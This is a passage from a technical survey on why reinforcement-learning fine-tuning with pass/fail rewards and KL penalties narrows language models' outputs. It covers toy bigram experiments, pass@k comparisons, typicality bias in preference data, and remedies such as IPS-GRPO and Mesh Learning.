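If every correct answer earns a reward of 1 and every wrong answer earns 0, the average reward is the share of answers that are correct. A policy that always repeats one correct answer scores 1, and so does a policy that produces every correct answer equally often. Dymetman calls this a degeneracy of pass/fail rewards, since infinitely many policies share the top score. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, add that the gradient is zero at all of them. Once a policy gives only correct answers, the reward no longer affects how often it gives each one. The final mix then depends on the KL penalty, if there is one, and on the path training took.

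### How the KL penalty breaks the tie

If the reference model passes the check with probability A, the decomposition in the previous section simplifies, for any policy q that gives only correct answers, to

KL(q‖π_ref) = KL(q‖filtered model) + log(1/A).

The last term is the same for all such policies, so the filtered model has the lowest penalty. In Dymetman's example with five outputs, where A is 0.5, the penalty is 0.69 nats for the filtered model and 2.30 for the single-answer policy.

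For any β above zero, the best possible policy is the target from the previous section. With pass/fail rewards, its pass rate is

μ = A e^(1/β) / (1 − A + A e^(1/β)),

and it keeps the reference model's odds among correct answers. Its missing mass relative to the filtered model is 1 − μ, and the forward KL from the filtered model to the target is −log μ. Both go to zero as β does, so Dymetman describes the filtered model as the limit that the KL penalty selects.

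β doesn't have to be very small for this. If the reference model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the target already passes 99.8% of the time at β = 0.05. Lowering β to 0.001 hardly changes the target, but it makes the penalty fifty times weaker. In the five-output example, the single-answer policy loses 0.08 to the filtered model at β = 0.05, measured in units of reward, and only 0.0016 at β = 0.001.

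### An infinite divergence

Dymetman shows that we cannot simplify a language model's training by dropping β and minimizing the reverse KL to the filtered model directly. The filtered model gives wrong answers a probability of exactly zero, while a softmax gives every answer some probability. Each wrong answer then adds an infinite term to the reverse KL, so the objective is infinite for every such policy and training cannot reduce it. Even the target has an infinite reverse KL to the filtered model at every β above zero, although it comes as close as we like by the other measures.

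The forward KL stays finite because it averages only over the filtered model's correct answers. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* therefore trains toward the filtered model with a family of divergences ranging from forward to reverse KL.

With a small β, the infinity becomes a large finite number. The reverse KL to the target is then approximately

(1 − pass rate)/β + KL(q‖π_ref) − log(1/A).

The next table applies the exact formula to the policies from the five-output example.

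| Policy | Pass rate | Missing mass against the filtered model | Reverse KL to the target, β = 0.1 | Reverse KL to the target, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 100% | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Filtered model plus 7% invalid outputs | 93% | 0.07 | 0.45 | 6.75 |
| Lopsided | 98% | 0.54 | 0.73 | 2.53 |
| Single-answer | 100% | 0.80 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

At β = 0.01, the single-answer policy ranks second, behind the filtered model, and the policy with 7% invalid outputs ranks last. If a network could represent the other three policies but not the filtered model, training would favor the single-answer policy, which has lost the most correct answers.

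### The misspecification argument

Dymetman uses this ordering to explain why language models collapse under misspecification, when no setting of the network's parameters reproduces the target. The explanation has three premises.

**The pass rate dominates when β is small**, as Dymetman proves. When we compare two policies, the difference in their pass rates is multiplied by 1/β, while the difference in their KL to the reference model is not. Even a slight advantage in pass rate therefore decides the comparison once β is small enough. In the table, the lopsided policy scores higher than the one with 7% invalid outputs when β falls below about 0.064.

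**A single memorized answer is easy for an autoregressive model to represent.** These models write one token at a time, so the model only has to learn one next token at each position in the answer.

**The filtered model is hard to represent.** At each step, the model has to adjust the probability of every possible continuation according to how likely it is to end in a correct answer. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some autoregressive models and simple checks, no autoregressive model can match the filtered one. Researchers suspect the same is true for everyday checks, such as whether a text contains a particular word, but haven't proved it.

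Dymetman therefore presents it as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem, that a small β drives a misspecified policy toward a few memorized answers. This collapse also requires that the network's limits make variety reduce accuracy, which misspecification alone does not guarantee. For example, a misspecified network might get the odds among fifty correct answers slightly wrong but make no extra mistakes. A policy with those fifty answers can then have the same pass rate as a policy with a single answer, and a lower penalty.

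### A model that cannot look back

Dymetman built a small example in which variety reduces accuracy. Each output is a sequence of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible sequences. The check accepts the nine sequences whose first and last tokens match. The reference model's outputs pass about 35% of the time. The policy is a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it can't use the first token when choosing the last.

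With so few sequences, Dymetman could calculate the objective and its gradient exactly, without sampling. Training took 8,000 steps at each value of β.

| 1/β | Entropy of the trained policy | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over many sequences |
| 5 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 10 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 20 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 100 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

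The pass rate rose to nearly 1, while the entropy fell from about 3.1 near the reference model to 0.04, compared with about 2.0 for the filtered model. At 1/β = 5, three sequences held 97% of the policy's probability. The other six valid sequences had almost disappeared, although they hold about 49% of the filtered model's probability.

The missing mass against the filtered model fell at first, as the policy stopped producing invalid sequences, and then rose to 0.67. Someone who tracked only the missing mass could have mistaken the policy's early narrowing for progress. The forward KL from the filtered model rose throughout, to about 6.3.

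Dymetman repeated the experiment with eight random reference models and found the same pattern. At 1/β = 50, the average pass rate was 0.996 and the average missing mass was 0.70. The entropy averaged 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.27, so some policies probably kept more than one sequence.

Other bigram policies come much closer to the filtered model. The best one that Dymetman found has a missing mass of 0.37, and the lowest forward KL is about 1.0. Dymetman concludes that the bigram family does not prevent a better fit. But the policy with the lowest forward KL passes the check only 39% of the time, barely more than the reference model. For a bigram policy to always pass, the middle token must identify the first, so each middle token can follow only one first token. Such a policy can produce at most three of the nine valid sequences. A trainer who wants near-perfect accuracy from this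 model therefore has to give up the other six.

### From three sequences to one

The policy then dropped two more sequences, which the limits of a bigram model do not explain. A bigram model that copies the previous token can produce 000, 111 and 222 in any proportions and always pass. These three sequences hold about 51% of the filtered model's probability, and 000 alone holds about a third. If the policy keeps the reference model's odds among the three, its KL penalty is about 0.4 nats lower than if it produces only 000. At 1/β = 10, this difference adds as much to the training objective as a four-percentage-point increase in pass rate. Gradient ascent therefore failed to find the three-sequence policy even though it scores higher on the objective at any β above zero.

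Dymetman reports that a trigram model also collapsed when β was small, even though it conditions on both earlier tokens and can match the filtered model exactly. Dymetman attributes this to the steep gain in pass rate early in training, which moves the policy toward a single answer before it gets near the filtered model. Starting from a policy trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, so the outcome depends on the starting policy as well as the objective.

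### Why the leading answer pulls ahead

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* offers an explanation that does not depend on misspecification. It starts from the same rule as the previous section's example with two valid answers: each answer's softmax parameter changes at a rate of p × a, its probability times its reward above the average. For two answers i and j, this gives

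d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

If answers i and j are both correct, a equals 1 minus the pass rate for each. The log-odds of i over j therefore change at a rate of (1 − pass rate) × (p_i − p_j), so the more likely answer, which the policy samples more often, becomes even more likely relative to the other.

The model in that example starts by answering 1 with probability 0.4 and 2 with probability 0.1, and we can follow it to the end. If z₁ and z₂ are the parameters of the two valid answers, exp(−z₁) − exp(−z₂) stays constant during training, and so does the sum of all three parameters. Together these determine the odds at any pass rate:

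| Pass rate | Odds of 1 to 2 | Share of 2 among valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| 90% | 10 to 1 | 9% |
| 99% | 30 to 1 | 3% |
| 99.9% | 93 to 1 | 1% |

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), prove that two variants of GRPO follow the same average path at different speeds, so the table applies to both. They also state the limit: if one correct answer starts strictly ahead of the others, its share of the correct answers tends to 1.

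*Expected Return* describes the odds as growing exponentially. In the table, they grow more slowly for equally good answers, because the training signal weakens as the policy makes fewer mistakes. The rarer answer still has about 1% of the probability when the pass rate reaches 99.9%.

Sampling makes this concentration worse. Lochab and colleagues trained a small softmax policy with three correct outputs and no KL penalty. Even when all outputs started with equal probability, chance differences between batches put one correct output ahead, and training amplified its lead until it dominated. They also point out that an answer is unlikely to recover once its probability is far below 1/K, where K is the number of answers sampled per problem. With 16 samples, an answer with a probability of 0.5% appears in only about 8% of batches. In the other batches, only its competitors get direct reinforcement.

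A language model doesn't have a separate parameter for each answer, so reinforcing one answer also changes the probability of others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* therefore groups answers that training tends to reinforce together. In a test on mathematics problems, these groups largely matched different solution methods. The paper proves, under conditions on the learning rate and answer length, that a model trained with GRPO or either of two related algorithms will with high probability put nearly all its probability on one group.

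### Is average reward the cause?

Whether maximizing expected return causes collapse depends on the optimization algorithm. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) compares ordinary policy gradients with natural gradients, which measure step size by the change in the policy's probabilities rather than in its parameters. A natural gradient changes an answer's parameter at a rate of a, without the factor p. Two correct answers have the same a, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* is therefore too strong in claiming that the objective itself causes collapse whatever the optimization algorithm.

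A policy with one parameter per answer that starts at the reference model would therefore approach the filtered model if trained with exact natural gradients and no KL penalty. The objective is still the average reward. d'Aliberti and colleagues also attribute the concentration to the optimization dynamics.

A KL penalty also changes where training can end. For a policy with one parameter per answer, the target is the only resting point that includes every answer, and it keeps the reference model's odds. But recovery from a collapsed policy can be very slow. Suppose two correct answers are equally likely under the reference model, and the policy gives one of them only 0.1%. At β = 0.01, with the step size of 0.1 that Dymetman used, doubling that share takes nearly 40,000 steps. Dymetman's runs lasted 8,000 steps, so they could have ended in a collapse that much longer training would have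 undone.

### Dividing the reward by the answer's probability

*Expected Return* proposes to cancel the factor p by dividing each answer's reward by that answer's current probability. The parameters then change at a rate of

dz_i/dt = r_i − p_i × (sum of all rewards).

The second term lowers the probability of any answer that has more than its share. The paper proves that, in this idealized setting, each answer's probability converges to its reward divided by the sum of all rewards, so with pass/fail rewards all correct answers end up equally likely. As with MARA, this equal split differs from the filtered model.

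A language model can reach the same final answer by many lines of reasoning, so in practice nobody knows that answer's probability. The method, IPS-GRPO (for inverse probability scaling), estimates the probability from how often the answer appears in a batch, and sets a minimum for the estimate to prevent extreme rewards. An answer that never appears in a batch still receives no reward.

The paper illustrates the problem on a grid with two equally rewarded endpoints, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO reached both early in training but eventually went almost always to the endpoint with more paths, even with an entropy bonus. IPS-GRPO kept reaching both, though it used only a few of the paths to each.

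A test on Gemma-3 4B, a small open language model, used puzzles with several valid solutions. The measure was the share of all valid solutions that the trained model produced:

| Task | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs consistent with some observations | 16% | 44% |
| Block structures consistent with a view from above | 32% | 90% |
| Logical expressions consistent with some data | 10% | 61% |

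These gains are large but depend on the settings. On the causal graphs, with the minimum probability set to 0.2, the share was 44% for batches of 16, 26% for batches of 32 and 42% for batches of 64. The paper interprets its tests of these settings as showing a trade-off between accurate and stable estimates, though a trade-off would not obviously produce the lowest share at the middle batch size.

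The results on molecules are harder to interpret. IPS-GRPO found 7,371 molecules with a reward of at least 0.80 on one task, compared with 5,695 for REINVENT. On a second task, limited to one family of reactions, it found 1,478 and REINVENT found 1. GX-Chen and colleagues' REINVENT baseline found thousands on a similar task with twice as many reward evaluations, so part of the gap may come from an unusually weak baseline. The number of good molecules is also weak evidence of how evenly a policy covers them.

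### Telling the explanations apart

Misspecification or training dynamics alone can make a model lose valid answers. The bigram model is misspecified, since it cannot pass every time and still keep all nine valid sequences. The trigram model and Lochab and colleagues' softmax policy have no such limit, so their collapse comes from training dynamics. The same is probably true of the "1 or 2" task from the previous section, since a language model can easily set the odds between two single-token answers.

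Replacing ordinary gradients with natural ones in Dymetman's example could separate the two causes. The natural gradient removes only the advantage of the more common answer. Misspecification depends on which policies the model can represent, which the natural gradient doesn't change.

| Policy | Ordinary gradient, small β | Natural gradient, small β |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram | One sequence (observed) | At most three sequences if it always passes (predicted) |
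| Trigram | Collapse (observed) | All nine valid sequences, at the reference model's odds (predicted) |

Exact natural gradients are impractical for large language models, but other evidence bears on whether these models could do better. d'Aliberti and colleagues built a set of puzzles whose checker also identifies which solution a model has found. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, with and without "replay". Replay stores one example of each distinct solution the model finds during training, then trains the model to imitate all of them equally.

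On new puzzles, the chance that two correct answers to the same puzzle differed was 0.4% after ordinary training and 38% with replay. The share of puzzles solved within eight attempts also rose, from 44% to 75%. Training 50% longer without replay did not close either gap. Since the same network could solve more puzzles and give more varied correct answers, its limits did not force it to concentrate on so few answers. This may not hold for long proofs or programs, where matching the filtered model requires the right probabilities at many more points.

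d'Aliberti and colleagues also varied β. A stronger KL penalty kept more variety but lowered the success rate. This doesn't separate the explanations, because both predict it.

A more direct test for language models would compare two policies trained from the same network, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating many samples from the filtered model. The filtered model is the reference model with its wrong answers discarded. A researcher would then score both policies on the reinforcement learning objective. The test would need problems that the reference model solves often enough to supply the samples, and a β of about 0.05 would make the difference in scores large enough to measure.

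If the imitating policy were broader and scored higher, the network could represent a better policy than the one reinforcement learning found, so the training would be at fault. If the narrow policy scored higher, that would support misspecification but not prove it, because imitation might also have missed the best policy the network can represent.

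## What fine-tuned language models have lost

Most of the collapses in the previous section involved tiny models, or puzzles whose solutions researchers can list in full. Nobody has such a list for most of what people ask of larger language models, so researchers usually compare a fine-tuned model with the model it started from. An early example is Kirk and colleagues' (2023) work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model of people's preferences provides the reward. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* cites it as one of the earlier reports that such training reduces diversity.

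A drop in diversity could mean that the model stopped giving good answers or bad ones. When answers can be checked, researchers can remove most of this doubt by counting only the correct ones.

### Base models that overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to versions of the same models trained by reinforcement learning on pass/fail rewards. They measured pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts, on mathematics, programming and problems with images.

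The trained models did better on a single attempt. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Another trained model began nearly 30% ahead of its base model but eventually fell behind.

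An invented example with two problems shows how both results can be true at once:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt, problem A | 30% | 90% |
| Success per attempt, problem B | 1% | 0.01% |
| Average pass@1 | 15.5% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 96% | 51% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern on Minerva. After training, more problems had a success rate near 100% and fewer had a rate of 10% or 20%, but more had a rate of exactly zero.

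Pruning bad methods would raise the success rate, so it cannot produce those extra zeros. The fine-tuning target does not explain them either, because with pass/fail rewards its pass rate is higher than the reference model's on any problem the reference model sometimes solves, whatever β is. The zeros must therefore come from training or from a failure to generalize to new problems.

One likely reason is that rarely solved problems provide little feedback. Yue and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem in their own training runs. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, and GRPO learns nothing from those groups. Meanwhile, updates from other problems can lower the model's success rate on that problem. With 32 answers per problem, 72% of groups would still have no correct answer. When Yue and colleagues sampled 32, pass@k improved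 slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k.

They also tried a KL penalty with a β of 0.001. Pass@1 was about the same as with no penalty, and pass@128 was much lower. The earlier calculations showed that a penalty this weak does little to protect rare answers, but that doesn't explain why it did worse than no penalty.

### Lucky guesses and wider training

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@k gives credit for right answers reached by wrong reasoning. The paper counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By this stricter measure, reinforcement learning improved results at every k.

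The objection is serious for competition problems. Answers in the AIME, a US mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this and read the reasoning behind the models' correct answers to the hardest problems they solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23. On the 2024 AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Most of these successes were not guesses, but the samples are too small to show whether a gap of a few percentage points is real.

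Programs and formal proofs are better evidence because guesses rarely pass the check. The starting models also overtook the trained ones on programming. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* tested theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. It trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 10,000 solvable problems and tested it on 200 others. Training close to reverse KL gave the best pass@1, while training close to forward KL gave the best pass@256. Across the models compared, pass@1 ranged from roughly 55% to 73%, while pass@256 ranged only from roughly 82% to 88%. Six points is 12 of the 200 theorems, so the loss of coverage was real but much smaller than the gain in reliability.

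Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning can add solutions that the base model lacked. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) calls the evidence sharply divided and proposes that probability moves differently in two stages of training. Wu and colleagues conclude that the usual reinforcement learning method mainly preserves the base model's solutions. They also cite the opposing view that this is true only in domains where the base model was already well trained, and that coverage can grow substantially elsewhere.

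*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that a model gets no reward on the problems it most needs to learn from, and argues that a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond the base model's. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model imitates solutions written by a stronger one, raised the whole pass@k curve well above the base model's. Both methods give the model something to learn from on problems where its own attempts nearly always fail.

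These results are consistent with each other if ordinary training is limited by what the policy samples. They do not establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general. Yue and colleagues studied particular recipes on open models of modest size, and they suggest trying longer training and interaction over several turns.

### Stories, jokes and names

No automatic checker can grade fiction, but some losses are still easy to judge. A story's hero can have almost any name, so a model that keeps choosing the same one has lost acceptable options rather than learned to avoid mistakes. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes names characteristic of particular models, such as "Elara" in stories by Google's Gemma models and "Elias" in those by other models. It cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring combination of a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053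 stories in one open model's fine-tuning data.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same narrowing with five separate requests for a joke about coffee. All five responses are the same joke, in which the coffee files a police report because it "got mugged". Each response is acceptable by itself, so only repeated requests reveal that other jokes are missing.

A narrow set of answers is not always a loss. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also cites a study by Liu in which 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions produced answers with a single meaning after preference training. These questions concern common misconceptions, and many have one true answer. A model that used to repeat a myth half the time and now always gives the truth would add to that percentage. The figure therefore combines the removal of wrong answers with the loss of acceptable ones.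 The repeated names and jokes are much clearer cases of loss.

### Preferences for familiar text

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the narrowing to the people who supply the preferences. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If annotators favor such text even when an alternative is equally good, the reward model will learn to do so too. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and write the reward as

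R(y) = true quality of y + α log π_ref(y),

where α measures the strength of the bias. Substituting this reward into the formula for the fine-tuning target gives

G(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(true quality/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Without the bias, two equally good answers keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model. The bias makes the exponent γ greater than 1, which shifts those odds toward the more common answer. Even a model that fit this target perfectly would produce rare answers less often than the reference model does.

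*Verbalized Sampling* looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. The paper compared 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The response that was more probable under a base model tended to receive the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

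These estimates do not show how strongly the bias narrows a real model, because they use log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For two 200-token responses, 0.57 per token corresponds to an α of about 0.003. The bias is most damaging when β, the weight of the KL penalty, is small. If the reward keeps the same scale, four-to-one odds would barely change at β = 0.1, where γ is 1.03, but would become about 200 to 1 at β = 0.001, where γ is 3.9.

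Equally correct responses can also differ in quality. The more typical one may be clearer or better organized, and a rater who prefers it for that reason is not biased. Part of the measured effect could therefore be a preference for better writing.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that more preference data would not remove the bias, because every annotator may share it, and that even a perfectly estimated reward would preserve it.

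### Example answers before reinforcement learning

Many models go through supervised fine-tuning on example answers before any training with rewards. This stage uses maximum likelihood, the mass-covering objective, but it can only cover what the examples contain. The lighthouse stories show that a few thousand examples can visibly change what a model writes.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that supervised fine-tuning has no fixed effect on diversity. The outputs may be more or less diverse than the target's, depending on the model and the dataset, and fine-tuning can correct either error. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Liu's study found that supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and that the later preference training reduced it.

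The supervised stage does cause problems in some settings. *PRISM* (2026) reports that when reinforcement learning on mathematics and code began from standard supervised fine-tuning, sampling collapsed. Training that exposed the model to several correct modes avoided the collapse. The choice of examples seems to matter more than whether examples are used at all.

Neither cause can explain the mathematics results of Yue and colleagues. Those models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without training on example answers, and an automatic check supplied the reward, so no annotator could favor familiar text. The explanation must lie in the objective, the training dynamics or the way the researchers sampled.

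### How much the sampling settings hide

Yue and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6 with a "top-p" of 0.95. A temperature below 1 makes probable tokens more probable. Top-p sampling then draws only from the smallest set of tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. If a solution could start with either of two tokens, the rarer one would be sampled under these settings only if its original probability were at least about 15%. If that probability fell from 20% to 10%, the token would disappear from the samples completely, although its probability in the model had only halved.

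Such settings could make a modest shift in the model look like a loss of support. Yue and colleagues also tested whether the trained model's lower entropy explained its lower pass@k. They raised its temperature until its outputs had as much entropy as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower entropy accounts for some of the gap but not most of it.

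Raising the temperature helps even less when training has made the alternatives very unlikely. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested models on choices among options that should have been equally likely. More than 94% of calls returned the same option. For some requests, the gap between the top option and the others exceeded 14 nats, or odds of at least 1.2 million to 1. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to 1 and would make the rest of the model's text much less coherent.

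### Changing the objective

If the objective or the training dynamics cause the loss, a different training method should keep more good answers from the same starting model. The Lean experiment supports this, since changing the divergence moved the trained model along a trade-off between pass@1 and pass@256.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* offers further support from optimization puzzles, such as finding short routes, that have many valid solutions of unequal quality. It adds a term to GRPO that compares the policy's own distribution over the answers in each batch with one that gives more weight to answers with higher rewards. On a measure of solution quality, the trained model reached 43.9% on text puzzles, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, and 43.1% on puzzles with images, compared with 38.4%.

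Better solutions suggest that the model kept searching longer, but the measure does not count how many different solutions the model can produce. The result is also weak evidence about the direction of the KL divergence, because the paper presents its method as an approximation to forward KL, but the added term is a squared error, which is symmetric in the two distributions. Like MARA and IPS-GRPO, the method cannot restore an answer that the policy no longer samples.

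### What prompting brings back

A language model's output distribution depends on the prompt. An answer that no longer appears in responses to one prompt may be common in responses to another, so its disappearance from the first does not mean that training erased it from the model.

Verbalized sampling, the method that gives Zhang and colleagues' paper its name, relies on this. Instead of asking for a joke, the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities, so a single typical joke no longer satisfies the request. On poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct requests, and human evaluation scores rose by 25.7%. By the paper's measure, it recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. More capable models benefited more.

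The probabilities may not be the important part of the method. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions that have many correct answers. The table shows the share of those answers that each prompt covered when the model listed up to 10, 100 or 1,000.

| Model and prompt | Up to 10 | Up to 100 | Up to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
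| Llama 8B, plain request for all answers | 48.0% | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| Llama 8B, original verbalized sampling | 44.1% | 89.3% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o, plain request for all answers | 48.2% | 92.8% | 94.1% |
| GPT-4o, original verbalized sampling | 44.5% | 77.6% | 92.0% |

The plain request did better in every column. For factual lists like these, the models have lost almost nothing, but fine-tuning has damaged their ability to pick a different item each time someone asks for one. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* makes the same distinction in its title.

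Creative writing is a less certain case. A third of the base model's diversity was not recovered, though some of that third may be incoherent text not worth recovering. Also, when a model writes a list, it can see its earlier items and avoid them, which it can't do in repeated sampling. The list may therefore include answers that the base model would almost never have given and omit others that it gave often.

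Prompting helps only users who know that something is missing. A person who asks for one piece of advice and finds it reasonable has no reason to ask for five. Prompting also does little for reinforcement learning if the model still produces the same few solutions to the training prompts.

### Reasoning strategies that become inaccessible

In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li report a more lasting loss. They probed models with prompts during training on pass/fail rewards and found that distinct reasoning strategies became harder and harder to access. They conclude that training removed useful methods along with redundant ones.

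Their definition of a strategy depends on how answers affect each other during training. Let U_i be the gradient of the log-probability of answer i with respect to the model's parameters. If training reinforces answer j, the log-probability of answer i changes by approximately

η × A_j × K_ij, where K_ij = U_i · U_j.

Here η is the learning rate and A_j is the training signal for answer j. A positive K_ij means reinforcing j also reinforces i. Two answers are neighbors if K_ij is positive and each responds almost identically to the reinforcement of every other answer. They belong to the same strategy if they have exactly the same neighbors.

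The definition does not refer to meaning. The evidence for the match with solution methods mentioned in the previous section is that K was much higher for pairs of answers that used the same method than for pairs that used different ones.

By the concentration theorem from the previous section, one strategy will very likely come to hold nearly all of the policy's probability for a given problem. This happens within a number of steps much smaller than the number of tokens in an answer, and it lasts until about 1/η steps. The theorem requires that accuracy stay strictly between 0 and 1 and that

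η ≪ clipping limit < 1 ≪ answer length ≪ 1/η ≪ (answer length)³,

where the clipping limit restricts how much one update can change the policy. The experiments used a learning rate of one in a million and answers of up to 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, which fits these conditions.

The strategy that training favors may not be the best one for a given problem. A strategy's advantage depends on the whole training set, so a method that works on many problems gains over one that is correct but specialized. Huang and colleagues note that a model may therefore give up the specialized method. This loss would do little harm on the training problems, but more on an unusual problem where only the specialized method works.

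### The late crash in accuracy

Huang and colleagues also describe a sudden drop in accuracy after a long period of improvement. They observed it in Qwen and Phi models and with five training recipes, including versions with a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty.

Their explanation combines the concentration theorem with a second result, that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to reach a given accuracy. If training keeps removing strategies, the model must eventually fall below that minimum.

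The second result is too weak to imply this conclusion. It counts strategies over the whole test set, and the minimum is roughly 2N^P if questions rarely share answers, where N is the number of questions and P is the accuracy. For 500 questions at 80% accuracy, the minimum is about 290. A model with exactly one working strategy per question has 500, so it can lose every alternative method and still meet the minimum.

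One example from the paper suggests that missing methods are not the only cause of the crash in accuracy. A collapsed model working on a physics question about a decaying particle reached the correct option many times, but it kept reopening the question, checked irrelevant details and failed to stop. An answer that never ends earns no credit, even if the model knows how to solve the problem, so a fall in accuracy alone cannot measure how many good strategies a model has lost.

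Accuracy did not collapse on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. Huang and colleagues explain that their second result does not apply when so many questions share the same few answers, so strategies can concentrate there without a collapse in accuracy.

### An early warning

Calculating K for every pair of answers during training would take too much memory. Huang and colleagues therefore propose the Mirrored Entanglement Index (MEI), which uses gradients with respect to the logits, the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. For a group of G answers with gradients v_1 to v_G,

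MEI = ‖v_1 + … + v_G‖² / (‖v_1‖² + … + ‖v_G‖²).

The index is close to 1 when the gradients point in unrelated directions and rises to G, which was 16 in these experiments, when they are identical. Huang and colleagues measured the index's normal variation in two models before reinforcement learning and set the alarm threshold at 1.013, three standard deviations above the average.

The index crossed this threshold early in GRPO training, well before its final surge and the fall in accuracy. That gives a trainer time to act, but the threshold is very sensitive. For 16 gradients of equal length, a value of 1.013 corresponds to an average cosine similarity of less than 0.001. Crossing the threshold shows that training has moved the model away from its initial state, but the model may not have lost a strategy yet. Its answers could also become more alike because it has dropped bad methods.

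### Training on several strategies

Huang and colleagues developed Mesh Learning to prevent this loss. Before training, another language model generates four methods for each problem without solving it. The policy then attempts the problem with each method, so the samples include all four.

An added penalty discourages the log-probability of one method's correct answers from rising more than the others' since the start of training. The penalty is zero when all methods have risen equally, as they have in the filtered model, which multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. Rare methods can therefore stay less likely than common ones, whereas MARA pushes individual answers to become equally likely.

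The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, over four attempts per question.

| Training | AIME 2026 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 21.6% | 62.5% | 13.7% |
| GRPO | 43.3% | 40.0% | 81.6% | 38.9% |
| GRPO with suggested methods | 43.3% | 40.0% | 81.6% | 37.8% |
| Mesh Learning | 56.7% | 48.3% | 86.8% | 47.9% |

The suggested methods alone brought no improvement, so the balancing penalty appears to be essential. The 2026 AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain of 13.4 percentage points there is equivalent to solving four more. The untrained model's GPQA score is below the 25% expected from guessing, so many of its answers must have failed for reasons such as format or length. Part of every method's gain on GPQA probably comes from fixing those failures.

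The results with many attempts are more direct evidence about lost solutions. At k = 128, Mesh Learning led the other training methods by 32.6 points on the 2026 AIME and 28.8 on the 2025 AIME. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model, the leads were 6.9 and 7.3 points. Lucky guesses could inflate scores at this k, but they could not easily produce a 30-point lead, because 128 random guesses would include the correct answer to a given problem only 12% of the time.

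Huang and colleagues also looked at ten answers that a model trained this way gave to a question about a geometric sequence. Three answers simplified powers and seven multiplied the numbers out. Answers that used the same method were more than 95% similar and differed only in minor word choices. On this problem, training had reduced the variety of wording but kept both methods.

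## Why the usual measures look healthy

Researchers found the lost behaviors described in the previous section by drawing many answers to each problem, or by comparing a trained model with the one it started from. Ordinary training provides neither kind of evidence. Someone training a sampler usually watches the ELBO and the effective sample size (ESS), and someone training a language model watches the average reward. All three are computed from the policy's own outputs. Xu cites work by He and colleagues in which neural samplers collapsed while their training objectives looked healthy.

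Suppose two target distributions have energy functions that agree everywhere in a region S, but the second also has low energies elsewhere. A policy that stays inside S produces the same samples, energies and log-probabilities under both, so anything calculated from them is the same, including the gradient. Yet the policy could match the first target perfectly and miss 90% of the second. The targets have different normalizing constants, but these are unknown during training, so they can't reveal the missing region.

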